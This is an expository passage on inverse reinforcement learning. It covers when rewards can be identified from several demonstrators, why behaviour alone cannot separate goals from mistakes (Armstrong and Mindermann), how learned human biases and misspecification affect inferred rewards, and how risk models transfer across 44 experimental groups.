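The averaged reward adds little to the behaviour it came from. If we put log π(a|s) back into the three equations, V = 0 solves them for any discount factor and any transitions. A maximum-entropy model would therefore predict the old probabilities in every new setting, which is why the driver in the second row still stays at the airport 33% of the time at the end of the shift. Lazzati and Metelli instead looked for the policy with the highest total reward, but the outcome was similar. On a 10-by-10 grid, they had the demonstrator move right and stop, then reversed the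 effect of the arrow keys. In the squares the demonstrator had visited, the new policy largely repeated the demonstrated key presses. If the demonstrator had pressed those keys to get somewhere, the new policy should not have copied them.

### Two demonstrators with the same reward

A second demonstrator can supply the missing information if both want the same things but face different circumstances. Suppose a second driver has the same rewards as the first but considers only the next half hour, so γ is 0. This driver stays at the station 73% of the time and at the airport 50% of the time. The log odds of staying (the logarithm of the probability of staying divided by that of switching) are 1 at the station and 0 at the airport. Because this driver ignores later rewards, the log odds equal the reward for staying minus the reward for switching.

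We still don't know how the two ranks compare. The patient driver's log odds are 1.69 and −0.69, so concern for the future adds 0.69 at the station and subtracts 0.69 at the airport. That amount is 0.9 times the difference in value between the ranks, so the difference is 0.76. By the formula for r, the reward for waiting is higher at the station than at the airport by log(0.844/0.335) + (1 − 0.9) × 0.76 = 0.92 + 0.08 = 1. We now know the whole reward function, except for a constant that we could add to all four rewards without changing anybody's behaviour.

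Rolland and colleagues work out when this succeeds in general. They write the formula for r once for each expert, as they call demonstrators, and set the two versions equal:

V₁(s) − γ₁ · Σ T₁(s′|s, a) · V₁(s′) − V₂(s) + γ₂ · Σ T₂(s′|s, a) · V₂(s′) = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)

Each combination of state and action gives one such equation. The right-hand side is known from observation, and the unknowns are the values V₁ and V₂ in each state, 2|S| in all, where |S| is the number of states. Because of the constant, the equations can never determine every unknown, so the matrix of coefficients has rank at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches this maximum.

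If the experts live in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test becomes simpler. We take the table of transition probabilities for one action, subtract the table for each other action, and stack the results. The stack must have rank |S| − 1. For the taxi ranks, with the station first, the tables are

stay: (1, 0), (0, 1)  switch: (0, 1), (1, 0)  difference: (1, −1), (−1, 1)

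The second row of the difference is the first row multiplied by −1, so the rank is 1, which is |S| − 1 for two states. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant. If a dispatcher instead ignores the drivers' decisions, "stay" and "switch" have the same effect, so the difference is all zeros and its rank is 0. Patience then no longer affects behaviour, both drivers act alike, and their choices contain no information about which taxi rank they prefer.

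Passing the rank test does not guarantee a good estimate from limited data, because the method relies on differences in the experts' behaviour, which are small when the experts are similar. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, solving the equations for the two ranks can multiply an error in the logarithm of an observed frequency by about seventeen. The method also assumes that both discount factors are known, although researchers cannot observe a driver's patience directly.

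The condition often held in simulations, including in all 100 environments that Rolland and colleagues generated at random, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held on a grid of 100 squares, both when the experts slipped at different rates and when they differed only in discount factor.

### What no number of demonstrators can reveal

Suppose we add the weather to the taxi example. Drivers cannot affect whether it rains, and economists call such a variable exogenous. A driver may hate or enjoy rainy half hours, but if the feeling is equally strong at both ranks and for both actions, it never changes a decision. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable that depends only on its own past, observing more experts can never be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Such variables are common in economics, where firms face demand and productivity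 shocks they do not control.

The gap may be harmless, because a reward that is wrong about rain still predicts behaviour correctly as long as people can't affect how much rain they get. It fails only when a new option lets them, such as a job in a drier city. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which two experts are enough to predict the best behaviour in a third environment. The condition holds exactly when watching a third expert there would add nothing to what the first two reveal about the reward. On a grid with random wind, four experts who had faced different winds were enough to predict the best policy under new winds, although the reward remained ambiguous.

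Another option is to assume more about the reward. In a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, two simulated firms produced only 552 independent equations, but the test required 799. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three accounting quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment) allowed the researchers to recover the weights exactly. This works only if the real reward is such a sum.

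### Demonstrators who want different things

All of these results assume that the experts share a reward. We can sometimes tell from the equations that they do not. The two ranks give four equations, but only three are independent, so the data must satisfy one condition. Concern for the future adds as much to the log odds at one rank as it subtracts at the other, so it cancels when we add the two log odds. Two drivers with the same rewards must therefore have the same total. The drivers above meet this condition, since 1 + 0 and 1.69 − 0.69 both equal 1.

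If we replace the patient driver with one who gets 2 from waiting at the airport and nothing from anything else, the new driver's total is 2, while the short-sighted driver's is still 1. The equations then have no solution, because no common reward fits both drivers.

If the new driver gets only 1 from waiting at the airport, both totals are 1 and the equations do have a solution. It gives −1.11 for waiting at the station, −2.11 for leaving it, and 0 for either action at the airport. This reward function reproduces both drivers' behaviour exactly, but it isn't the true reward function of either. The short-sighted driver prefers waiting at the station to waiting at the airport by 1, while the solution puts waiting at the airport higher by 1.11. If the short-sighted driver became as patient as the other, the solution would predict staying at the station 33% of the time, but the true figure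 would be 84%.

Larger environments provide more checks. With 100 squares and four moves there are 400 equations, at most 199 of them independent, so the data must meet at least 201 conditions. Data from people with different rewards are less likely to meet them all by chance. But with a finite record, even data from two identical people will miss each condition slightly. The researcher has to decide how large a mismatch counts as a difference in reward, and with few demonstrations real differences can be mistaken for noise.

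One precaution is to observe a single expert adapting to a changing environment, which Rolland and colleagues note would serve as well as observing several experts. This requires assuming that the expert's reward stays the same, which may be easier to defend than assuming that two people share a reward.

### A shared reward with individual deviations

Many datasets contain demonstrators of uneven skill attempting the same task. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, assumes that they share a reward with feature weights θ, but that demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is that person's deviation. Each demonstrator also has a precision, βᵢ, which multiplies Q in the logit rule. As precision rises from 0, a demonstrator goes from acting at random to nearly always taking the action that looks best to them.

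Fitting adjusts each demonstrator's εᵢ until the model matches that person's feature totals. It adjusts θ using the mismatches from all demonstrators, with more weight on the more precise demonstrators. If the model does better than a demonstrator under that person's estimated reward, fitting lowers that person's precision.

Without a further constraint, the fit could set θ to zero and put each person's entire reward into εᵢ. This would match the demonstrators just as well, but with no shared reward, a newcomer would get a reward of zero for everything. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore add a penalty on the squared size of the deviations εᵢ. A heavier penalty makes the inferred rewards more alike, much as a smaller between-person variance does in partial pooling.

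If the data fully determined each person's reward, penalising everyone's squared deviations equally would place the shared reward at the average. That makes sense when deviations are errors that cancel out. If they are differences in taste, the average has the same weakness as the single centre in partial pooling. For example, if one driver gets 1 from waiting at the station and another gets 1 from waiting at the airport, the shared reward would be 0.5 for waiting at either. The penalty also doesn't protect against a false shared reward. Even if IRLEED were given each driver's discount factor, it could explain the short-sighted and the patient driver above with a false shared reward and no deviations, so there would be nothing to penalise.

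In the first experiment, simulated demonstrators on a grid visited one corner too often. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL gave that corner too high a reward, and IRLEED largely corrected this. Across 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, policies based on IRLEED's reward did 30.3% better on average. The conditions were favourable, because each group had five demonstrators whose deviations were random and centred on zero, and so tended to cancel out. Deviations caused by a shared habit or misconception would not cancel out.

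Another experiment combined games by a trained program with games by skilled human players. In Space Invaders, a comparison method that does not model individual deviations scored 755 with the combined data, about the same as with the program's games alone. IRLEED improved from 768 with the program's games to 910 with both. Human games alone were nearly useless to either method, partly because the recordings had different colours and timing. Beliaev and Pedarsani measured how well the learned policies played, but checked whether the inferred reward was right only in the grid experiment. They concede that the true shared reward is only one of several that fit equally well.

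### Rewards that must fit every group

While IRLEED records how people differ, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, try to remove those differences from the reward. They assume that all the experts pursue the same goal but have their own preferences about how to reach it. If a researcher pools the experts' data, their most common habits look like part of the goal. For example, if most drivers happen to take the same bridge to the airport, a reward inferred from the pooled data may favour crossing that bridge.

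Their method keeps the groups of demonstrators separate and adds a penalty for each one. In the simplest version, the penalty is

λ · ‖average features in the group's paths − average features the model expects‖²

A reward that fits a small group badly gets a large penalty, even if it fits the largest group well. Because a neural network computes the features, training can also change them, and will favour those on which the groups agree, such as progress towards the destination.

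On a grid, three groups of very unequal size took different paths between opposite corners. Pictures of the learned reward showed that it overfitted to the demonstrated paths without the penalty, or with an ordinary penalty on large weights, but reflected all three paths with the new penalty. A larger test used simulated walking robots, with ten demonstrations for each type of robot. The researchers altered the robots' bodies or the friction of the ground, then trained new agents on the learned rewards. Over a range of changes in body mass, the penalty improved performance for three of the five robots and did not worsen it for the other two.

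The robot results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each robot from the strengths that performed best. The diversity in the demonstrations came from random noise added to a trained program's actions, so the test shows some resistance to noisy demonstrations but provides little evidence about people with different aims. A reward that leaves out everything the groups disagree on could be a cautious guess about a stranger, but it is a poor description of a known person with unusual tastes.

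### Priors learned from related demonstrations

When demonstrations of a task are scarce, related tasks can show which rewards are plausible. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that runs different errands but should avoid obstacles and keep its distance from people on all of them. A method trained on many errands should not have to relearn these shared requirements from two or three demonstrations of a new one.

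Their method learns a starting point, θ, for the reward network. For each training task it takes a few demonstrations, moves the network a small step from θ to fit them, and checks how well the result predicts other demonstrations of the same task. It then changes θ to improve those predictions:

minimise over θ: Σ L_test(θ − α · ∇L_train(θ))

L is the maximum-entropy loss, α is the step size, and the sum runs over tasks. The method looks for a θ that a small step can adapt to each task, whether or not θ is good at any task beforehand. A few steps can't move the network far from θ, so θ acts as a prior. If each task were a person, θ would correspond to the population average in partial pooling, and the number and size of the steps would determine how much weight a new person's own data received. Xu and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of task with images as input and found that it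 needed substantially fewer demonstrations than earlier methods.

Learning such a starting point can take a lot of practice, since the agent has to train in the environment of every training task. The method in *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) needs only recordings of the other tasks, and the agent practises on the new one. The reward has two parts. One network takes a demonstration and a move, and predicts whether the move belongs to the same task. It is trained on recordings of many tasks, with moves from other tasks and from the agent as counterexamples. Another network estimates how many steps the agent is from the states an expert would visit, and the agent receives a reward for reducing that distance. The distance reward addresses the problem Szot and colleagues found, because it guides the agent in states that no demonstrator visited.

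Over nine navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the average from picking the best of nine rival methods for each task. A meta-learning method in the tradition of Xu and colleagues averaged 11.0%, but Liu and Zhang attribute this to how much of a fixed budget its preliminary training used, so the figure does not show that such priors fail when the budget is large enough. In block stacking, performance improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four and levelled off between four and eight. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the new method averaged 85% over five tasks and three standard methods averaged 70%, a smaller gap than with few demonstrations.

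All these priors come from a variety of tasks. A robot can learn from them what picking up a mug has in common with opening a drawer. A prior about what people have in common would require demonstrations from many people, and we can't infer how many from the fact that four tasks were enough for stacking blocks.

### Human players on new maps

Most of the demonstrators so far were computer programs, but Kim, Jeong and colleagues used people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (November 2026). In one computer game, 52 players crossed a road on foot. In another, 47 players overtook cars on a highway.

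Standard IRL assumes that people plan over an unlimited future. If someone looks only two seconds ahead, the inferred reward has to account for the resulting behaviour, which is one instance of the general difficulty of separating goals from errors. Kim and colleagues train several agents on a common reward. Each agent counts rewards directly over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for the rest. Another network weights the agents' predictions according to the current situation, so the model can represent a player who plans further ahead in some traffic situations than in others.

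The model's top-rated action matched the player's 64.7% of the time in the pedestrian game and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard AIRL. But its probabilities in the pedestrian game were barely better than chance. Its average log probability was −1.58, equivalent to giving the player's actual action a probability of 0.21 each time, while guessing evenly among the five actions would give 0.20. (Standard AIRL scored −15.7 because it gave many of the players' actions a probability near zero.) A network that copied the players' actions without inferring a reward was right 68.9% of the time in the pedestrian game and 79.4% on the highway, and its probabilities were also better than the model's. Inferring a reward could still be useful if the rules of the game changed, but the study did not test this.

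The researchers also looked for links between planning and personality. In the pedestrian game, players whose inferred planning depth varied less tended to report more anxiety, with a correlation of −0.30. Controlling for players' game scores weakened the correlation to −0.23, which was no longer statistically significant.

All the accuracy figures come from maps and scenarios that were not used in training. Kim and colleagues held out eight of the 40 maps in the pedestrian game and four of the 22 traffic scenarios on the highway, and everyone in each task saw the same set. They held out no players, so the results don't show how well the model would predict someone it wasn't trained on.

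## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

We could recover the two taxi drivers' reward because we knew how they turned rewards into actions. Both followed the logit rule, and we knew their discount factors. Nobody knows this much about a real person. A driver who waits at the station every night may like it there, or may want to earn as much as possible and not realise that the airport pays better.

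Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well a person plans. They write the person's policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, as π = p(R). Here R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues goals, including biases, false beliefs and bad habits. To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows the full policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

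### Four explanations of one driver

Suppose a driver always stays at the station and always leaves the airport. At least four combinations of planner and reward produce this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | 1 for waiting at the station | Keep the driver at the station |
| Picks the worst policy | −1 for waiting at the station | Stop the driver waiting at the station |
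| Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Picks the best action for the next half hour | 1 for staying at the station or leaving the airport | Repeat what the driver does |

All four rows give the same behaviour in every situation, so observing the driver further cannot favour one over another. Under the reward in the last row, every habit is a goal. That reward is also the average that Lazzati and Metelli derived for a demonstrator who always takes the best action.

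Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that returns the same policy whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

This matters if a machine is to act for the driver. Its regret is the reward the best policy would earn minus the reward its own policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function. To see why, take any reward R. The machine's regrets under R and −R add up to the gap in reward between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. If R gives 1 for the station and −1 for the airport, a machine that takes the driver to the station has a regret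 of 0 under R and 2 under −R. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 under both.

A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, saw little new in this theorem and advised placing more emphasis on the result about simplicity.

### Preferring simple explanations

Some rows of the table look contrived, and a preference for simple explanations might exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both (Kolmogorov complexity). Preferring short programs amounts to a prior in which each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability.

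Their argument starts from the fact that applying a planner to a reward takes one short instruction. Any planner and reward that fit the driver therefore give the driver's policy almost immediately, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to become the fixed routine with zero reward, or the short-sighted planner with a reward for each observed action, so these two explanations are within a few bits of the simplest one possible. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a short instruction, so the driver's true reward and its opposite are about equally simple. If they differ by three bits, one is eight times as probable as the other, and no amount of data will change that ratio.

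A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language so that the true explanation is a single symbol. The argument applies to languages in which the extra instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's goals and mistakes would have to specify the strength of this bias for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, but people from different cultures disagree about this, and even one person's views can conflict.

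Complexity alone does not establish the conjecture. Goals and biases produce the behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour might contain them, which would make the true explanation one of the simplest. A possible answer is that such a program would still not mark which of its parts are goals and which are mistakes. The result about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the true explanation is the simplest, its opposite is almost as simple.

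Other measures of simplicity do no better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate explanations among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the explanation that pairs a routine with zero reward, but not one that explains behaviour in some situations by routine and in others by a reward for each observed action.

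Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour can have very different consequences once a machine maximises them. A similar ambiguity in physics is harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use either theory, because the predictions are the same.

### What more people would add

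Observing a thousand drivers would not help, because we could draw a table like the one above for each of them. A larger sample gives a better estimate of how drivers behave, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows their behaviour perfectly.

We could assume that all drivers share a planner. If they behave differently, that planner can't be the fixed routine, which would make them all behave alike. The assumption rules out little else, because a single planner can fit any set of drivers as long as those who behave differently have different rewards. For example, all of them might still be picking the policy that is worst by their own rewards.

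Assuming that people share a planner is useful once we know what some of them want. If a hundred drivers are competing for a prize for the most fares, we can see what mistakes they make, then allow for the same mistakes when inferring what other drivers want. Similarly, assuming that people share a reward is useful if we know how well some of them plan. But the behaviour of the other drivers cannot confirm that they make the same mistakes or want the same things.

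Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work out how much more people add under such assumptions. All demonstrators share a reward, and the researcher declares for each one a limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. A reward function survives only if every demonstrator stays within their limit under it. Each new person can only shrink the surviving set, and is certain to do so if

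ε < α / |Z|

where α is the share of time the newcomer spends on combinations of state and action that nobody has tried before, and |Z| is the number of combinations already tried. (The rewards are scaled to add up to 1.) If the others have tried 50 combinations and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.004.

With a limit of 1, observing a demonstrator rules out no rewards. No number of demonstrators can rule out a reward that is equal everywhere, so routine remains a possible explanation for their behaviour. The limits have to come from outside the data, and limits that are too strict can rule out the true reward.

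### Predicting behaviour without knowing goals

A forecaster often doesn't need to separate goals from mistakes. McFadden needed to know how many commuters would take the train, and his forecast didn't depend on whether they were right to take it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish imitating people from finding out what they want. A false reward is acceptable for imitation if it helps, but not for finding out what people want.

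This reply avoids the regret result because a forecaster does not maximise the inferred reward, but it does not help a machine that should do better than the people it learned from. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer could copy the person perfectly, but to improve on the person it would need a model of which actions are mistakes, and more accurate predictions do not supply one.

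Real forecasters do not have such a table, and to predict choices in new situations they need some account of why people act as they do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour also only partly reveals people's beliefs about how the world works. One driver may avoid the airport because the queue is long, and another because they wrongly believe the road there is closed. Both stay at the station today, but shortening the queue would change only the first driver's behaviour.

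### Assuming particular mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or planning that observation cannot supply, and they think people share such assumptions when they judge one another. These assumptions might draw on how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though she makes the same call. To use that difference, an observer would need a further assumption about what the steps in Alice's thinking refer to.

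*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes specific biases. Its simulated person can have false beliefs and can discount hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, for some constant k. People who discount this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Only some of them foresee this change of mind. The method uses a person's recorded walks to calculate how probable each combination of tastes, beliefs and biases is.

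In one test, a simulated person ate twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café, which they reached by a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. A model without the bias infers that the person prefers doughnuts, but the model that included it gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. Of 50 people who judged the same walks, 54% agreed, which is too close to half to count as confirmation.

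This approach answers the no-free-lunch theorem by rejecting its premise that any planner is possible. It allows only planners that pursue their goals imperfectly, which excludes any that seek the worst outcome. However, the person's real bias may not be among those it allows. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but someone using a model that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

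Even knowing a person's bias may not be enough to infer their goals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym where joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefit 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person joins. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the best policy, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

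### Learning the mistakes from many tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a demonstrator's biases from data, assuming that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption still allows a planner that always picks the worst policy, so they also assumed either that the researcher knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

The planner was a neural network that took a maze and a reward and returned a policy. When the rewards were known for some mazes, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 of those and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour in 8,000 mazes. They also tried adjusting both together without the initial training. The 12 simulated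 demonstrators included short-sighted, overconfident and hyperbolically discounting ones, each with and without random noise. The table gives averages over all 12.

| How the planner was chosen | Actions predicted in new mazes (%) | Reward earned, as share of maximum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 59 | 67.0 |
| Assumed to follow the logit rule | 59 | 79.7 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 60 | 89.5 |
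| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 61 | 86.4 |
| Learned with no such start | 69 | 2.6 |

The last column shows how much true reward a machine would get by maximising the inferred reward. Without the initial training, the method predicted actions best but inferred almost worthless rewards. We would expect this failure from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, yet the method would have ranked first in a test that measured only predictions on held-out tasks.

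Starting from an optimal planner regularises the model towards optimal planning. This succeeds where a preference for short programs fails, because it favours planners that pursue their goals well.

The network also introduced errors. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed a nearly optimal planner, acting on the rewards inferred from an optimal demonstrator achieved 98.1% of the maximum, about ten percentage points more than with the learned planners. The score was also over 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise, but under 10% for two of the noisy demonstrators. They concluded that the losses from planning with a network outweighed the gains from learning the biases.

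They tested no real people, and they call it a very strong assumption that one bias holds across many tasks. Learning one person's biases from another would similarly require assuming that both people share the same biases. A person's biases may also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error assumes a fixed policy, and instead studies demonstrators who are still learning.

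### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Any planner that researchers assume will be wrong to some degree. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) began a general study of which errors matter, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured how much. The second paper scores the distance between two reward functions from 0, if both rank all policies the same way, to 1, if the rankings are opposite. An error in the precision of the logit rule does no harm, since it only multiplies the reward by a constant. But any error in the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more.

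The cause is that we can choose any value V for each state, which is also why we could not determine one demonstrator's reward even when we knew the planner. Suppose we believe that the driver who stays at the station 84% of the time has a discount factor of 0.9, and we infer a reward with V = 0 at the station and V = 1,000 at the airport. This reward fits the driver's behaviour perfectly because its large rewards and penalties cancel. If the driver's real discount factor is 0.91, they no longer cancel, leaving a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every half hour that ends at the airport, so a machine maximising this reward would keep the driver there.

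A limit on the size of rewards would exclude that example. However, Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking even when all rewards have the same overall size. If one person chooses A over B 50.1% of the time and another does so 49.9% of the time, they behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. Confusing the two would do them little harm, so a reversed ranking is sometimes less serious than it sounds. But the problem also arises outside worst cases. In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate report that, in experiments, Chan and colleagues found large errors in rewards inferred with a wrong model of behaviour, and smaller errors as the model improved.

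Narrow decisions are easier to interpret. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no choices in which the only unknown is how a person trades off two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20% implicitly counts a missed case as four times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer can learn about this trade-off only from uncertain cases, because clear-cut ones reveal nothing about it. Under certain conditions, the observer can identify the trade-off exactly even if the person decides imperfectly.

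*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee for longer chains of decisions, if the demonstrator acts in every environment as if pursuing one reward close to the true one. A machine trained on the learned reward then does about as well in a new environment as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual estimation error. The guarantee covers a driver who is slightly wrong about what the job requires. Because the driver makes the same mistake everywhere, the method cannot distinguish it from a goal, and the machine will learn to make it too.

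## Risk choices transferred between 44 groups of subjects

A forecaster may not need to separate goals from mistakes, but does need to know how much accuracy a model loses on new people and new choices. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues measured this loss for decisions about risk in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2025). They collected data on 44 groups of experimental subjects, fitted models to one group at a time, and tested each fitted model on the other 43. Two of the four models were economic theories of risk with a few parameters, and the other two were general-purpose machine-learning methods that contain no theory of risk.

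### Putting a price on a lottery

The subjects stated their certainty equivalents for various lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person considers as good as the lottery. For example, someone who is indifferent between a sure $3 and a coin toss for $10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $3 for the toss, although its average payout is $5.

Expected utility theory explains the gap with a curve v that converts money into utility. A lottery that pays z₁ with probability p, and z₂ otherwise, has the utility

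p · v(z₁) + (1 − p) · v(z₂)

and its certainty equivalent is the amount of money with that same utility. A common curve for gains is v(z) = z^α. If α is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the person avoids risk. Take a 10% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, which pays $10 on average. With α = 0.8, its certainty equivalent is (0.1 × 100^0.8)^(1/0.8), or $5.62.

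Many people would pay more than $10 for such a long shot, and a curve of this kind cannot explain that unless it also makes them like risk in general. Cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, replaces the probability p with a weight:

w(p) = δ·p^γ / [δ·p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

A γ below 1 raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, while δ shifts all the weights up or down. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, a probability of 10% gets a weight of 21%, and the certainty equivalent of the same lottery rises to $14.26. A 90% chance of winning would get a weight of only 71%, and the person would value the lottery at $64.70, below its average payout of $90. The version in the study has a fourth parameter, β, which bends the curve for losses as α does for gains. When γ and δ are both 1, the theory is the same as expected utility.

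The two machine-learning methods learn from the prizes, the probability and the subjects' answers. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts lotteries into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $50, chosen to reduce its prediction error the most. Its prediction for a new lottery is the average answer in that lottery's group. Each tree uses a different random resample of the data, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. The other method, kernel regression, gives more weight to training lotteries that resemble the new one.

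Both methods extrapolate poorly. A forest cannot predict a value outside the range of answers it was trained on, and the kernel regression's predictions fall towards zero for lotteries unlike any in the training data.

### Training on one group, testing on another

The 44 groups came from 14 papers, one of which, a study of risk preferences in 30 countries, supplied 30 groups. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers, with an average of about 2,750. The researchers converted all prizes to dollars of equal purchasing power. None of the four methods uses information about the person answering, so each predicts the same certainty equivalent for everyone who faces a given lottery. Since subjects value the same lottery differently, even the best possible prediction leaves some error.

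Let e(A, B) be the typical error, in dollars, of a method trained on group A and tested on group B. (It is the square root of the average squared error.) Andrews and colleagues use three measures:

transfer error = e(A, B)

normalised transfer error = e(A, B) / lowest e(B, B) of any method

transfer deterioration = e(A, B) / e(B, B) of the same method

Suppose that prospect theory has an error of $6 for Japanese subjects when trained on French subjects, and $5 when trained on Japanese subjects. Suppose also that the best method trained on Japanese subjects has an error of $4. The transfer error is then $6, the normalised transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Normalised transfer error, which the 2025 paper calls transfer shortfall, makes groups comparable when some are harder to predict than others or faced larger prizes. In the worst pair of groups, every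 method had a transfer error of roughly $20,000 or more, presumably because the stakes were so different.

Training on each group and testing on every other gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors per method. The researchers pool them and report the interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To see what this implies for a group nobody has studied, imagine a 45th group drawn in the same way as the others. There are now 45 × 44 = 1,980 possible pairs, of which we have observed 1,892, or 95.6%. If nothing distinguishes the new group in advance, the error we are about to make is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. The chance that it falls within the interval is therefore at least 0.956 × 0.9, or 86%. In general, with n groups, r of them used for training, and an interval from percentile 1 − τ to percentile τ, the guarantee is

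(2τ − 1) · (n − r) / (n + 1)

This is a forecast interval for a single future error. Data from more groups would raise the guaranteed probability that the interval contains the error, but would not shrink the interval to a point, because some pairs of groups are less alike than others.

### Small gains within groups, large losses between them

Andrews and colleagues first tested each method within groups. They split a group's answers at random into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The random forest and the kernel regression both predicted better than either theory in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the forest's.

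The differences between groups were much larger. The table gives the 86% forecast intervals.

| Method | Transfer error ($) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

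The lower ends of all the intervals are about the same, so every method sometimes transfers almost perfectly, but the machine-learning methods do much worse in the bad cases. The forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, though rarely by much, and in one pair its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's.

Expected utility, the least accurate theory within groups, had the lowest upper limit on normalised error. Its low deterioration is less impressive because it has only one parameter to adjust, so it gains little from retraining on the new group. A rule with no parameters would have a deterioration of exactly 1.

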